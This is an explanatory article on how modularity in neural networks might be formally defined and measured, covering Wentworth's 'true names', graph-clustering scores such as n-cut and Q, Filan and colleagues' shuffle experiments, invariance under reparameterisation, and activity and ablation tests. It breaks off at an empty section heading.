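# Defining modularity in neural networks: what a formal definition would need to capture

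## What a definition of modularity is meant to do

The modularity of a neural network is the degree to which it divides into parts that interact strongly within themselves and weakly with one another. Biologists use the word in much the same sense for organs and gene networks. Philosophers of mind have their own long-running debate about "modules", which became prominent with Jerry Fodor's 1983 book, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009). Researchers who study artificial neural networks have several formulas for scoring modularity but don't agree on which of them, if any, measures the right thing.

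An artificial neural network is a function built from many small, similar units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum to get its activation. A common choice of function is the rectified linear unit, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\max(0,z)$, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the activations of the previous layer as input. A large network has billions of weights and biases, which training adjusts until the network's outputs on a set of examples are right often enough.

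A network's weights are fixed after training, but its activations depend on the input. Any claim about what a neuron usually does is therefore a claim about some input distribution, meaning the inputs the network is run on and how often each occurs. For example, the same image classifier will have very different activations on photographs of animals than on random noise.

This procedure doesn't require the finished network to have parts with separate functions, but engineers would like it to. Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks* that programmers can analyse, modify or reuse one component of conventional software without changing the others, because components interact through well-defined interfaces. A neural network usually isn't divided this way, so proving something about its behaviour requires reasoning about the whole network at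 once. Lee and colleagues found that verification scaled better on networks they could split into smaller pieces.

Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, have a more ambitious hope that if a network kept its goals in one module, they might find that module and read it. In *Selection Theorems*, a series of posts on modularity, McDougall, Bushnaq and Avery (2022) imagined locating the goals while the system is still weak, freezing those weights, and continuing to train the rest. They highly doubted that this would work, and described it only to explain why they cared about the groundwork. Their project began at that year's AI Safety Camp, a research programme, with the alignment researcher John Wentworth as mentor.

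The group's first-pass definition is that a system is modular to the extent that one can describe it in terms of discrete modules that communicate more within themselves than with each other. Most people would accept this, but it doesn't specify what counts as communication, what the modules are made of, or how to compare a network of two loosely joined modules to a network of ten. The group wanted a formula that answers these questions correctly, even for networks nobody has looked at yet. They borrowed a term for such a formula from Wentworth.

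### True names

Wentworth (2022) introduced the term "true name" in *Why Agent Foundations?* as an answer to Goodhart's law, the observation that a proxy stops being a good proxy once people optimise for it. He illustrates the law with a story in which planners reward a Soviet nail factory for the number of nails and get tiny, useless ones, then reward it for total weight and get lumps of steel. Wentworth disagrees with the common conclusion that every formula is an imperfect proxy and will fail in the same way, and he offers a counterexample from security engineering.

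Suppose a team designing secure electronics worries that the device leaks its internal signals by radio, so they make the radio emission have zero correlation with the internal signal. An adversary still recovers information by using fourth-order statistics, which average products of four signal values, whereas correlation uses products of two. For example, let the internal signal $X$ take the values −2, −1, 1 and 2 equally often, and let the radio emission $Y$ be $X$ multiplied by a random sign that is equally likely to be plus or minus. The random sign makes the average of $XY$ zero, so the correlation is zero. But $Y$ always has the same size as $X$. The average of $X^2Y^2$ is therefore 8.5, compared with 6.25 for independent signals with the same spread, and an eavesdropper who squares the recordings will detect the dependence.

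Now suppose the team had aimed for zero mutual information instead. Mutual information measures, in bits, how much knowing one quantity tells about another:

$$I(X;Y)=\sum_{x,y}p(x,y)\log_2\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

Mutual information equals one bit in the small case above, so it detects the leak that correlation misses. It is zero only when $p(x,y)=p(x)p(y)$ for every pair of values, which means that observing the radio signal doesn't change the probability of any internal signal. No processing of $Y$ can then reveal anything about $X$. Correlation was a proxy for leaked information that stopped working once someone optimised against it. On Wentworth's account, mutual information is the true name of leaked information, meaning a mathematical formulation that continues to work as intended under a lot of optimisation.

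He also suggests looking for true names by studying many different instances of a concept and trying to abstract the same formula from each, since a good formulation should turn up wherever the concept does. His check on a formula, the "acid test", is to show by both proof and experiment that systems satisfying it also have the other properties people expect of the concept. In the discussion under the post, he cited force as a precedent. Physicists trust the modern definition largely because experiments keep confirming the relation between force, mass and acceleration, each of which can be measured separately.

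### What the 2022 post asked of a measure

McDougall's group took from this the lesson that one should write down constraints before hunting for a formula. Their post contains four.

A modularity score must describe a network together with a partition, which assigns every unit to exactly one module. McDougall and colleagues consider it meaningless to ask how modular a system is without saying what the modules are. To get a single number for a network, they would use the partition with the highest score, because they see it as in some sense the most natural way to divide the network.

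The measure must also behave sensibly at the extremes. A perfectly modular network should be one made of two fully connected subnetworks with no connections between them. The least modular should be one in which every pair of modules shares the same amount of information, however the network is partitioned. As the post notes, a partition that puts the whole network into a single module has no communication between modules, because there is only one. Since the measure takes the best partition, it would then score every network as perfectly modular. Some baseline or penalty has to prevent this, but the post does not settle what it should be, or how many modules a partition ought to have.

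Lee and colleagues ran into a relative of this problem and dealt with it explicitly. Their definition concerns classifiers, networks that assign an input to one of several classes. It compares the original with a set of component networks, each of which scores one class or group of classes, and it concentrates on inputs near the decision boundary, where a tiny change in the input flips the predicted class. The combined components must disagree with the original on at most a fraction ε of the inputs within distance τ of that boundary. On its own, this condition would let through several complete copies of the original network, which agree with it perfectly. So Lee and colleagues add two limits. For the sets of units $S_i$ and $S_j$ that any two components use,

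$$\frac{|S_i\cap S_j|}{|S_i\cup S_j|}\le\gamma,$$

and no component may use more than a share $1-\eta$ of the original units. This disposes of the copies. It does not make the definition a measure of modularity in the 2022 sense, however, because it contains no term for communication between parts. Its components run side by side, and may share units up to the limit γ.

McDougall's group also wanted a definition to cover modules within modules. An animal is made of organs, organs are made of cells, and cells contain proteins that are themselves modular. A usable measure should also apply inside a module it has already identified, where communication that counted as internal at the coarse scale becomes communication between parts at the finer one.

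Their last constraint, which most shaped what they tried next, was that the score should depend on how information flows and not on how the network is wired. Take a ReLU neuron with two inputs that always lie between 0 and 1, incoming weights of 1 and a bias of −5. The sum never rises above −3, so the activation is always zero, and the neuron's outgoing weights have no effect however large they are. A score based on wiring would still count them. Counting connections that do carry a signal can also mislead, since two of them may cancel each other out. They had a further reason for the constraint. They hoped eventually to prove theorems about when evolution or training favours modular systems, and their hunch was that these processes select for something informational, with modular wiring as a by-product. They then sketched a measure that sets one part's activations artificially and records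 how another part responds.

### What later work adds

A measure should also produce the same result for two sets of weights that compute the same function. Suppose a ReLU neuron in module A takes all its inputs from A and sends its output only to module B. If we multiply its incoming weights and bias by 100 and divide its outgoing weights by 100, module B receives exactly the same input as before, because $\mathrm{ReLU}(100z)=100\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$. But a score that compares raw weights will make the network look far more modular, because the neuron's weights within A are now larger and its weights to B are smaller.

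A change of weights that leaves the network's function unchanged is called a reparameterisation. The requirement that a description of a network stay the same under reparameterisation comes from Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*. Their example is the attention head, a component of the transformer networks behind current language models. Two of its weight matrices, $W_V$ and $W_O$, affect the output only through their product $W_OW_V$, so replacing them with $MW_V$ and $W_OM^{-1}$, for any invertible matrix $M$ of the right size, leaves the output unchanged. They argue that trained networks have many more ways to change the weights without changing the function than these textbook cases, and that this freedom hides the structure researchers are looking for.

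Part of that extra freedom exists only relative to data. Bushnaq and colleagues compare a network with weights θ to the original with weights θ* by averaging the squared difference of their outputs over a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of $n$ inputs:

$$L_B(\theta\mid\theta^*,\mathcal{D})=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{D}}\lVert f_\theta(x)-f_{\theta^*}(x)\rVert^2$$

When this is zero, the two networks agree on every input in $\mathcal{D}$ but may differ elsewhere. The network with the rescaled neuron matches the original on every possible input. A definition of modularity should at least be invariant under changes like this rescaling, which preserve the network's output on all inputs.

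A definition also has to specify what modules are made of. Imagine a layer of two neurons in a network that uses one number, $a$, to tell shapes apart and another, $b$, to tell colours apart. If one neuron carries $a$ and the other carries $b$, each neuron does one job. If instead the activations are $(a+b)/\sqrt2$ and $(a-b)/\sqrt2$, both neurons respond to both properties, and no grouping of neurons separates the two jobs. But adding and subtracting the activations recovers $a$ and $b$, up to a constant factor. The modules in this case are directions in the space of activations, not neurons. McDougall's group raised this possibility in a closing note to their post, where they called their thinking about it "in its infancy".

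A network can appear to have no modules if we look for them only among groups of neurons. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) trained recurrent networks, which feed their activations back into themselves over time, on eleven cognitive tasks. They scored how cleanly they could damage one task while sparing another. For one pair of tasks, in networks with a smooth nonlinearity (tanh), groups of neurons chosen by their responsiveness scored 0.00, and the best grouping found by search scored 0.08. Allowing the modules to be rotated directions raised the score to 0.37, and allowing a more general linear change of coordinates raised it to 0.47.

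A definition should therefore leave the choice of units open. But the more transformations a researcher is allowed to try, the more likely it is that one of them will make almost anything look separable, so the definition also needs to include safeguards. Saha and colleagues, for example, limit how far their linear maps may distort the space, and run the damage tests on data they did not use to find the modules.

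A definition also needs to specify the inputs on which modularity is measured. The silent neuron described earlier is silent only while its inputs stay between 0 and 1; if both reach 4, the sum is 3 and the neuron fires. Any score that depends on activations can change in the same way when the inputs do. When a reader asked about this in 2022, someone replied on behalf of McDougall's group that no single true distribution of activations exists, and that the training data seemed the most sensible choice because it is the environment the network was built for. Lee and colleagues likewise define their disagreement rate over an explicit input distribution. Specifying the inputs is a modest requirement compared with defining modularity without reference to any inputs, which is much harder and is in tension with the aim of measuring information flow.

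Two more requirements follow from Wentworth's test, though his post does not discuss modularity. People want modules so that they can study, test and remove them separately, so a high modularity score should predict what happens when they do. The standard check is ablation, or switching a part off. If A and B are separate modules, ablating A should harm A's function and spare B's, and ablating B should do the reverse. Neuroscientists call this a double dissociation. Saha and colleagues use it as their criterion for modularity, which is reasonable, but it means that ablation cannot also independently confirm their definition. It could provide an independent test of a measure built from weights or from information.

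The measure must also stay reliable under optimisation. If a developer trains a network to score well, the network should end up modular, but the hundredfold rescaling above shows how easily a weight-based score can improve while the traffic between modules stays the same. The problem arises even when nobody trains for modularity. There are about $6\times10^{29}$ ways to split a hundred neurons into two groups, so searching for the highest-scoring split is already strong optimisation. That search is likely to find any flaw in the measure, as it would with the single-module partition.

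### Whether modularity has a true name at all

Perhaps no formula can meet all of this. One commenter on Wentworth's post asked what the true name of a crab or a ghost would be. Some useful words may have no exact formulation. The same commenter observed that a clean theory can still be of little help: the Standard Model of physics covers everything that matters in protein folding, yet predicting how proteins fold took AlphaFold, itself a trained neural network.

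Wentworth's general answer to such doubts is that temperature, force and electric charge were all once vague intuitions, and each now has a robust formula and an instrument to measure it. Another commenter added that every field looks like a heap of unrelated facts before it has a theory, but agreed that the crab question is probably ill-posed. The dispute is thus partly about which vague concepts can be made precise, as temperature was, and which lead to ill-posed questions. The history of science does not settle which kind of concept modularity is.

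A different objection went after the radio example itself. Nobody can confirm that two physical signals have exactly zero mutual information. Flip two fair coins three times each, get heads, heads, tails from both, and the sample suggests that each coin carries information about the other, though neither does. Wentworth replied that Goodhart's law is a problem of generalisation and not of approximation. Suppose a proxy $u'$ stays within ε of the true quantity $u$ everywhere. Let $x'$ be the option that maximises the proxy and $x^*$ the one that is truly best. Then

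$$u(x')\ \ge\ u'(x')-\varepsilon\ \ge\ u'(x^*)-\varepsilon\ \ge\ u(x^*)-2\varepsilon,$$

so optimising the proxy costs at most 2ε. Real failures, like the nails, happen because the proxy is close to the target in familiar cases and nowhere near it in others. On this view a modularity measure may be noisy, or expensive to estimate, and still be the right one.

The argument is sound, but one commenter found a gap, unrelated to approximation, in the radio example. Suppose the secret key is a random bit, the device's electricity use is a second, independent random bit, and the radio emits 1 exactly when the two differ. The radio signal then has zero mutual information with the key, but an adversary who also reads the electricity meter can work out the key with certainty. The remedy is to require zero mutual information between the key and all of the adversary's possible observations combined,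 which means specifying what those observations include. So even this leading example of a true name is safe only relative to a stated setting, much as a modularity score depends on stated inputs.

Wentworth's inequality also requires a true quantity $u$ for the proxy to be near. Such a quantity exists for leaked information, but by the crab objection, there may be none for modularity. In real networks, low communication between parts, clean results under ablation, and freedom to change one part's weights without disturbing another could occur separately, and then no single number would stay close to all three.

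## Clustering the graph of weights

The simplest modularity scores depend only on the strength of the connections between a neural network's neurons, not on what the network computes. Network scientists already had such scores for friendships, web pages and metabolic reactions. To use them on a neural network, researchers first turn it into a graph, a set of nodes with edges between some of them. Each edge has a number for its strength.

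In *Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular*, Filan, Hod and colleagues (2020) made every neuron a node, including the inputs and outputs. They drew an undirected edge wherever one neuron feeds another and set its strength to the absolute value of the weight, so weights of −2 and 2 give edges of equal strength. They left out the biases.

This method suits a multilayer perceptron, a network in which every neuron in one layer can feed every neuron in the next, but other architectures need different methods. Convolutional networks, which process images, slide small grids of weights across the picture, and all the neurons in one "channel" share the same grids. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) made each channel a node and weighted the edge between two channels by the sum of the absolute values in the grid that links them. Attention heads in transformers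 are harder to represent as a graph, because how strongly they pass information from one word to another depends on the input. McDougall's group did not expect scores based on architecture to carry over from convolutional networks to transformers.

In a small example perceptron, inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ feed two ReLU neurons, $h_1$ and $h_2$, which feed outputs $y_1$ and $y_2$. All biases are zero. The weights are 1 from $x_1$ to $h_1$, 0.5 from $x_2$ to $h_1$, 1 from $x_2$ to $h_2$, 1 from $h_1$ to $y_1$, and 1 from $h_2$ to $y_2$. The obvious partition is $\{x_1,h_1,y_1\}$ and $\{x_2,h_2,y_2\}$, with only the 0.5 edge between the modules.

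### Scoring a partition

One might simply look for the partition with the least weight between modules. In 2006 the physicist Mark Newman, in *Modularity and community structure in networks*, explained why this fails. The single-module partition wins, and if we forbid it, splitting off a single node often wins instead. He argued that a good division has fewer edges between groups than chance would produce. The Q score measures this:

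$$Q=\frac{1}{2m}\sum_{i,j}\left(w_{ij}-\frac{d_id_j}{2m}\right)\delta(c_i,c_j)$$

Here $w_{ij}$ is the strength of the edge between nodes $i$ and $j$, $d_i$ is the total strength of the edges at node $i$ (its degree), and $m$ is the total strength of all edges. $\delta(c_i,c_j)$ is 1 if the two nodes are in the same module and 0 otherwise. The subtracted term is the strength we would expect between $i$ and $j$ if we placed the edges at random but kept each node's degree the same on average.

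In the example, $m$ is 4.5, and each module contains edges of total strength 2 and half of the edge ends. Q is therefore $2\times(2/4.5-0.5^2)$, or 0.389. A one-module partition always has a Q of zero, which provides the baseline that the 2022 constraints did not specify.

Even random graphs have some partition with a positive Q, and how high it goes depends on the graph's size and density. Biologists who evolve small networks in simulation therefore often report a normalised version,

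$$Q_m=\frac{Q-Q_{\text{rand}}}{Q_{\text{max}}-Q_{\text{rand}}},$$

where $Q_{\text{rand}}$ is the average for graphs with randomly placed edges and $Q_{\text{max}}$ is the highest value such a network could reach.

Q's baseline fits neural networks badly in one respect. It assigns an expected edge strength of $1\times1.5/9$, about 0.17, to the pair $x_1$ and $x_2$, although neurons in the same layer of a perceptron are never connected. Every pair of same-layer neurons in a module therefore lowers Q.

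Filan and colleagues used the normalised cut, or n-cut, instead. For clusters $X_1,\dots,X_k$,

$$\text{n-cut}(X_1,\dots,X_k)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{W(X_i,\bar X_i)}{\text{vol}(X_i)},$$

where $W(X_i,\bar X_i)$ is the total strength of the edges that leave cluster $X_i$, and $\text{vol}(X_i)$ is the sum of its nodes' degrees. A lower n-cut means a more clustered network. (Some textbooks halve this formula.) In the example each cluster has a volume of 4.5 and loses 0.5, so the n-cut is $0.5/4.5+0.5/4.5$, or 0.222.

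Dividing an n-cut by the number of clusters, $k$, makes it easier to interpret. Suppose we pick a cluster at random, then pick one of the edge ends in it, with stronger edges more likely to be picked. Filan and colleagues show that the chance of this edge leading out of the cluster is the n-cut divided by $k$, which is 11 per cent in the example. *Community detection in graphs* (2009), a review of the field, describes the same idea using a walker who moves from node to node at random and is more likely to follow strong edges. When the n-cut is low, the walker rarely changes cluster.

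### How spectral clustering finds the clusters

Nobody knows an efficient way to find the partition with the lowest n-cut in a large graph. Spectral clustering replaces the problem with an easier one. Take two clusters $X$ and $Y$. Give every node in $X$ the number $f_i=\sqrt{\text{vol}(Y)/\text{vol}(X)}$ and every node in $Y$ the number $f_i=-\sqrt{\text{vol}(X)/\text{vol}(Y)}$. A little algebra then shows that

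$$\text{n-cut}(X,Y)=\frac{\sum_{i<j}w_{ij}(f_i-f_j)^2}{\sum_i d_if_i^2}.$$

Only edges between the clusters contribute to the top line, because nodes in the same cluster have the same number. The hard part of minimising this ratio is that $f$ may take only two values. If we let each node have any number at all, and require only that $\sum_i d_if_i=0$, the solution is an eigenvector of a matrix, which computers find quickly. (An eigenvector is a list of numbers that the matrix merely multiplies by a constant, its eigenvalue.)

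The general procedure, as described by von Luxburg (2007), in *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering*, has four steps:

1. Put the edge strengths into a matrix $W$ and the degrees on the diagonal of a matrix $D$, and compute the normalised Laplacian, $L_{\text{norm}}=D^{-1}(D-W)$.
2. Find the $k$ eigenvectors of $L_{\text{norm}}$ with the smallest eigenvalues. Each has one entry per node.
3. Use a node's $k$ entries, one from each eigenvector, as its coordinates in a $k$-dimensional space.
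4. Sort the points into $k$ groups with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each point to the nearest of $k$ centres, moves each centre to the middle of its group, and repeats until the groups stop changing.

In the example, the smallest eigenvalue is 0, and its eigenvector has the same entry for every node, so it does not separate them. The second eigenvalue is 0.163. Its eigenvector has the entries 1.20, 1.00 and 1.20 for $x_1$, $h_1$ and $y_1$, and −0.60, −1.25 and −1.49 for $x_2$, $h_2$ and $y_2$. K-means then recovers the obvious partition into these two groups. The node $x_2$ is closest to the boundary because it also feeds $h_1$.

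Von Luxburg proves that if a graph consists of $k$ pieces with no edges between them, exactly $k$ eigenvalues are zero and all the nodes in a piece get the same coordinates, which makes them trivial to cluster. Trained networks rarely separate this completely, and according to *Community detection in graphs*, it is unclear how close the solution to the easier problem comes to the true minimum. Researchers therefore report the n-cut of the partition their algorithm found, and a partition with a lower n-cut may exist.

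### Trained networks against shuffled ones

In 2020 Filan and colleagues trained perceptrons with four hidden layers of 256 neurons on three sets of small images: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothes) and CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles, in images they shrank and converted to greyscale). They then pruned the networks, removing weights during further training until 90 per cent were zero. One reason for pruning was that pressure to use fewer connections may be what makes living systems modular.

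They divided each network into four clusters and compared its n-cut with those of 320 copies in which they had randomly shuffled the weights within each layer. Shuffling preserves the number of zeros and the sizes of the weights, so if the trained network has a lower n-cut than all 320 copies, the cause must be how its weights are arranged.

All ten networks trained on Fashion-MNIST were more clustered than all of their shuffles, as were seven of the ten trained on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, only one network was, and five were less clustered than all of their shuffles. Filan and colleagues also trained networks with dropout, which sets randomly chosen activations, in this case half of them, to zero during training. They found that dropout made networks more clustered, with 29 of the 30 exceeding all of their shuffles, although it might be expected to do the opposite because it encourages each neuron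 to rely on many others.

The 2021 experiments used 12 clusters and, for most networks, 50 shuffles. Pruned MNIST networks had an average n-cut of 8.880, against 9.183 for their shuffles. With dropout, the averages were 8.350 and 9.247. The first gap is about ten times the standard deviation of the shuffles' scores and the second about 23 times, so chance does not plausibly explain either.

However, the gaps are small in absolute terms. Dividing by 12 shows that 74 per cent of the connection weight at an average cluster leads out of it, compared with 77 per cent in the shuffled copies. Dropout brings this down to 70 per cent. These shares are high partly because there are so many clusters, since assigning neurons at random to 12 equal groups would send about 92 per cent of the weight outside. But even with four clusters, half the weight leaves an average cluster. These networks are more clustered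 than chance would make them, but far from having modules that interact mostly within themselves. In 2021 Filan and colleagues called the property "clusterability", and concluded only that it gives hope that networks are also modular in some sense.

Pruning lowers the n-cut more than it widens the gap between trained and shuffled networks. On MNIST without dropout, it lowered the trained networks' average n-cut from 10.024 to 8.880 and the shuffled networks' average from 10.165 to 9.183, so most of the drop comes from having fewer connections. The gap widened from 0.14 to 0.30 without dropout and from about 0.33 to 0.90 with it.

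Convolutional networks gave mixed results. None of the 40 small ones that Filan and colleagues trained and pruned on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST had a lower n-cut than all its shuffles. A larger design, VGG, did on CIFAR-10 in all five runs with both dropout and pruning. Six well-known networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, each had a lower n-cut than at least 99 of 100 shuffles, though sometimes the difference was very small. Inception-V3, for example, had an n-cut of 2.906, against 2.938 for its shuffles. Filan and colleagues think its low n-cut probably reflects its modular architecture, which the shuffled copies keep.

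### What the shuffle comparison leaves open

If a network has a lower n-cut than versions of it with shuffled weights, the sizes of its weights alone do not explain the low n-cut. This does not show that the clusters do different jobs. Filan and colleagues tried several datasets to find out what causes the clustering.

They first trained networks on 60,000 images of random noise with random labels, which was too many for the networks to learn. After pruning, these networks were no more clustered than their shuffles. They then cut the set to 3,000 images and trained for longer. Without dropout, the networks memorised the labels, and all ten were more clustered than their shuffles, with an average n-cut of 8.746 against 9.154. Clustering therefore seems to come from learning and not from the training algorithm alone. But memorising random labels has no subtasks that could be split between modules,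 and the networks that did it were about as clustered as those that learned to recognise clothes. This is some evidence that a low n-cut doesn't require separate functions.

A second test used a task with two obvious parts. Filan and colleagues squeezed two digits side by side into one image. In one version, the digits belonged to different classes chosen at random and the network had to give the last digit of their sum, which should favour processing each half separately. In the other, both digits belonged to the same class and the network only had to name it. As hoped, the gap between the trained network and its shuffles was larger in the first version (0.72) than in the second (0.11) for pruned networks. When they repeated the experiment with clothes, using each item's class number, the gap was only slightly larger for the sums, and the n-cut itself was higher (8.637 against 8.447). The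 result of a third test counted against the idea that parts of a network specialise in different kinds of input. Networks trained on a mixture of digits and pictures of vertical lines had n-cuts between those of networks trained on either alone.

Shuffling also destroys structure other than modules. The borders of MNIST images are nearly always black, so training probably concentrates the important weights on pixels near the middle, and a shuffle spreads them evenly over all the pixels. Some of the gap between trained and shuffled networks could come from losing this concentration, which Q's baseline accounts for because it keeps each node's degree. Filan and colleagues partly addressed the problem with a second shuffle that moves only the non-zero weights, so each neuron keeps the same connections with different strengths. The trained networks still had lower n-cuts, but this shuffle doesn't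 preserve a neuron's total connection strength either.

The strangest results came from networks trained with $L_1$ regularisation, a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights. After pruning, those trained on MNIST had an average n-cut of 10.063, while their shuffled versions averaged 2.72. By this measure, shuffling made the networks far more modular, probably because it left a few neurons connected only to each other. A cluster of two such neurons adds nothing to the n-cut, so the algorithm can lower the total by splitting them off. Filan and colleagues saw something similar in networks trained with $L_2$ regularisation, a penalty on squared weights. Some had an n-cut near zero because small groups of neurons were effectively disconnected from the rest. They retrained these networks until the n-cut was well above zero, because they felt that the low score didn't reflect the bulk of the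 network. This was sensible, but it relied on a notion of modularity that the n-cut does not capture.

### Choosing the number of clusters

Spectral clustering needs the number of clusters in advance, and minimising the n-cut can't supply it, because a single cluster always scores zero. Filan and colleagues chose four in 2020 to save computing time without making the partition too simple. In 2021 they used 12 and checked other values. These are the average n-cuts of pruned MNIST networks:

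| Clusters | Trained | Shuffled | Trained with dropout | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.330 | 0.332 | 0.323 |
| 4 | 2.000 | 2.042 | 1.840 | 2.039 |
| 7 | 4.556 | 4.710 | 4.222 | 4.712 |
| 10 | 7.137 | 7.397 | 6.688 | 7.421 |
| 12 | 8.880 | 9.183 | 8.350 | 9.247 |

With four or more clusters, the trained networks score lower than their shuffles, and dropout widens the gap. With two clusters, the difference disappears, and no network scores lower than all its shuffles. Filan and colleagues conjecture that their results hold for any number of clusters that is neither very small nor close to the number of neurons. The two-cluster case may be an exception because the lowest-scoring way to split these networks in two is to cut between layers. Shuffling within layers doesn't change the total weight between one layer and the next, so such a cut scores the same before and after.

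The eigenvalues can also help in choosing the number of clusters, $k$. A common heuristic, which von Luxburg discusses, is to choose $k$ so that the first $k$ eigenvalues are small and the next is much larger. The example network has eigenvalues 0, 0.163, 1, 1, 1.837 and 2, so the heuristic clearly gives two clusters. A gap this clear is unlikely in a network where most of each cluster's edge weight goes to other clusters.

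Newman's method determines the number of groups from the graph. It tries to split the graph in two, then tries to split each part again, and stops when no further split would raise Q, so it can leave a graph whole. Newman contrasts this with dividing tasks among the processors of a parallel computer, where the number of groups is known beforehand and the tasks must be divided even if no division is natural. Asking whether a neural network has modules at all is like Newman's problem, because the number of groups is unknown and there may be no natural division. But when his method stops depends on Q's baseline, which includes expected edges between neurons that a layered network cannot connect.

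### Rescaling a neuron

Both scores change under the kind of rescaling described earlier, which leaves the network's function the same. In the example, divide the two weights into $h_1$ by 10 and multiply the weight out of it by 10, or do the reverse. The original two modules then score as follows:

| Weights into $h_1$ | Weight out of $h_1$ | n-cut | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0.5 | 1 | 0.222 | 0.389 |
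| 0.1 and 0.05 | 10 | 0.015 | 0.274 |
| 10 and 5 | 0.1 | 0.754 | 0.095 |

The n-cut varies by a factor of about 50. The first rescaling makes the network more modular by the n-cut but less modular by Q, which penalises the imbalance between the two modules. Rescaling can also change the best partition. In the last row, $\{x_1,x_2,h_1,y_1\}$ and $\{h_2,y_2\}$ have an n-cut of only 0.365, so a search would now put $x_2$ in the other module.

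Filan and colleagues accounted for this freedom when they trained networks to have a low n-cut. After each training step, they rescaled every hidden neuron so that its incoming weights and bias, taken together as a vector, had length $\sqrt2$, and they adjusted the outgoing weights to compensate. Otherwise, as they explain, training would lower the n-cut by rescaling neurons, without making the network more modular "in any real sense". They did not apply this step when they measured ordinary networks, although for convolutional networks with batch normalisation, which rescales each channel, they did fold that rescaling into the weights. Ordinary training doesn't reward a low n-cut, so rescaling probably did not produce their main results. But the freedom to rescale does make it hard to compare n-cuts between networks trained in different ways, since the training method may affect how weight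 is shared between a neuron's inputs and outputs.

Their normalisation gives all three versions of the example the same n-cut, 0.263. That removes the ambiguity, but the n-cut still depends on the chosen length. With a length of 1 instead of $\sqrt2$, it would be 0.201. Filan and colleagues chose $\sqrt2$ to keep the benefits of a standard way of setting initial weights, a reason unrelated to modularity.

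Even after normalisation, other changes that preserve the function can alter the score. Suppose the hidden layer has a spare neuron whose weights are all zero. We can turn it into a copy of $h_1$ and halve the outgoing weights of both, and $y_1$ will not change. If the copy joins the first module, the normalised n-cut rises from 0.263 to 0.390, because $x_2$ now feeds two neurons in that module instead of one. A score that was the same for all networks with the same function would have to treat the two neurons as one, which cannot be done by rescaling neurons one at a time.

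### Biases, and doing without data

McDougall's group objected in 2022 that the graph leaves out the biases, which can decide whether a ReLU neuron ever fires, and called this omission "a pretty big red flag". If $h_1$ has a bias of −5 and the inputs stay between 0 and 1, $h_1$ never fires, so $x_2$ has no effect on the first module. With a bias of +5, $h_1$ fires on all of these inputs. The n-cut is 0.222 in both cases.

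The 2021 normalisation includes the bias when it computes a neuron's length, but this doesn't help because only the size of the bias matters, not its sign. The normalised n-cut is 0.049 with a bias of either −5 or +5. The score therefore changes a great deal with the size of the bias, regardless of whether the neuron fires.

The objection applies equally to Q computed from a network's weights. McDougall's group hoped that Q at least correlates with real modularity in many networks, but rejected it as a fundamental definition.

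One argument for using the graph is that $h_1$, with a bias of −5, still fires on larger inputs. A score measured only on inputs between 0 and 1 would miss the connection from $x_2$, while the n-cut counts it. Filan and colleagues emphasise that their definition uses only the learned weights, not data or activations. Anyone with the weights can therefore compute it without the training data, and choosing different test inputs can't change the result. The value of this independence depends on whether a module should have to be a module on every possible input.

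It doesn't fully answer the objection, though, because some neurons never fire on any input. For example, a neuron in the second hidden layer might receive only the outputs of ReLU neurons, which are never negative. If all its incoming weights and its bias are negative, it can never fire. The weights and biases alone are enough to show this, yet the graph still counts the neuron's connections. A better score could use the biases and still not depend on data.

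## Activity and ablation: which parts serve which function

A low n-cut doesn't show that a cluster of neurons has its own function. To find that out, researchers have to run the network. They can then check whether a part is active during a task, meaning that its activations vary with the task's inputs, and whether it is necessary for the task, meaning that performance falls without it. A part can meet either condition without meeting the other.

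Saha and colleagues trained recurrent networks on a task from neuroscience in which each trial provides noisy evidence about motion and colour, and a signal for which of the two to judge. They used linear regression to find the direction in the network's 256-dimensional hidden state that best predicts the motion evidence, and it accounted for 77 per cent of the variation. But removing this direction at every time step lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point, so the network carried the information there without depending on it.

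Ablating a neuron can also disrupt a network when the neuron's output never changes and so carries no information. Suppose a neuron always outputs 5 and feeds a ReLU neuron that has a bias of −5 and one other input between 0 and 1. If we set the constant neuron to zero, the ReLU neuron's sum never rises above −4, and it stops firing. Replacing the constant neuron's output with its average would change nothing. Whether a task "needs" a part therefore depends on what the experimenter puts in its place, and the ablation experiments in this section all put in zero.

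Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, tested whether the two approaches find the same groups. They trained 249 small perceptrons on MNIST and scored the similarity of every pair of neurons in a layer. "Upstream" scores compare how two neurons respond to inputs, for example by the covariance of their activations. "Downstream" scores compare how small changes in the two neurons affect the output. They grouped similar neurons by maximising Q. Different upstream scores usually produced similar groups, and so did different downstream scores, but upstream groups had little in common with downstream ones. Untrained networks showed the same mismatch, and training reduced it only slightly, so it may come more from the scores themselves than from anything the networks learned.

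One of the downstream scores comes close to a formula for "interacts weakly". For neurons $i$ and $j$ with activations $h_i$ and $h_j$, it is

$$S_{ij}=\frac{1}{K}\left|\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\partial^2L}{\partial h_i\,\partial h_j}\right|,$$

where $L$ is the network's loss (its error) on input $k$ and $K$ is the number of inputs. If the loss is the sum of one function of module A's activations and another of module B's, then $S_{ij}$ is zero for every pair with one neuron in each. The score has a weakness, however. It adds up the derivatives before taking the absolute value, so two neurons that interact strongly, but in opposite directions on different inputs, can also score zero.

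Lange and colleagues also suggest why dropout made networks more clustered in Filan and colleagues' experiments. In their own networks, dropout raised Q more than any other kind of regularisation but barely changed the number of clusters. Neurons within a cluster had become near-copies of each other, perhaps so that one could replace another that dropout had switched off. They point out that this redundancy has little to do with what people normally mean by a module.

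### Ablating clusters of neurons

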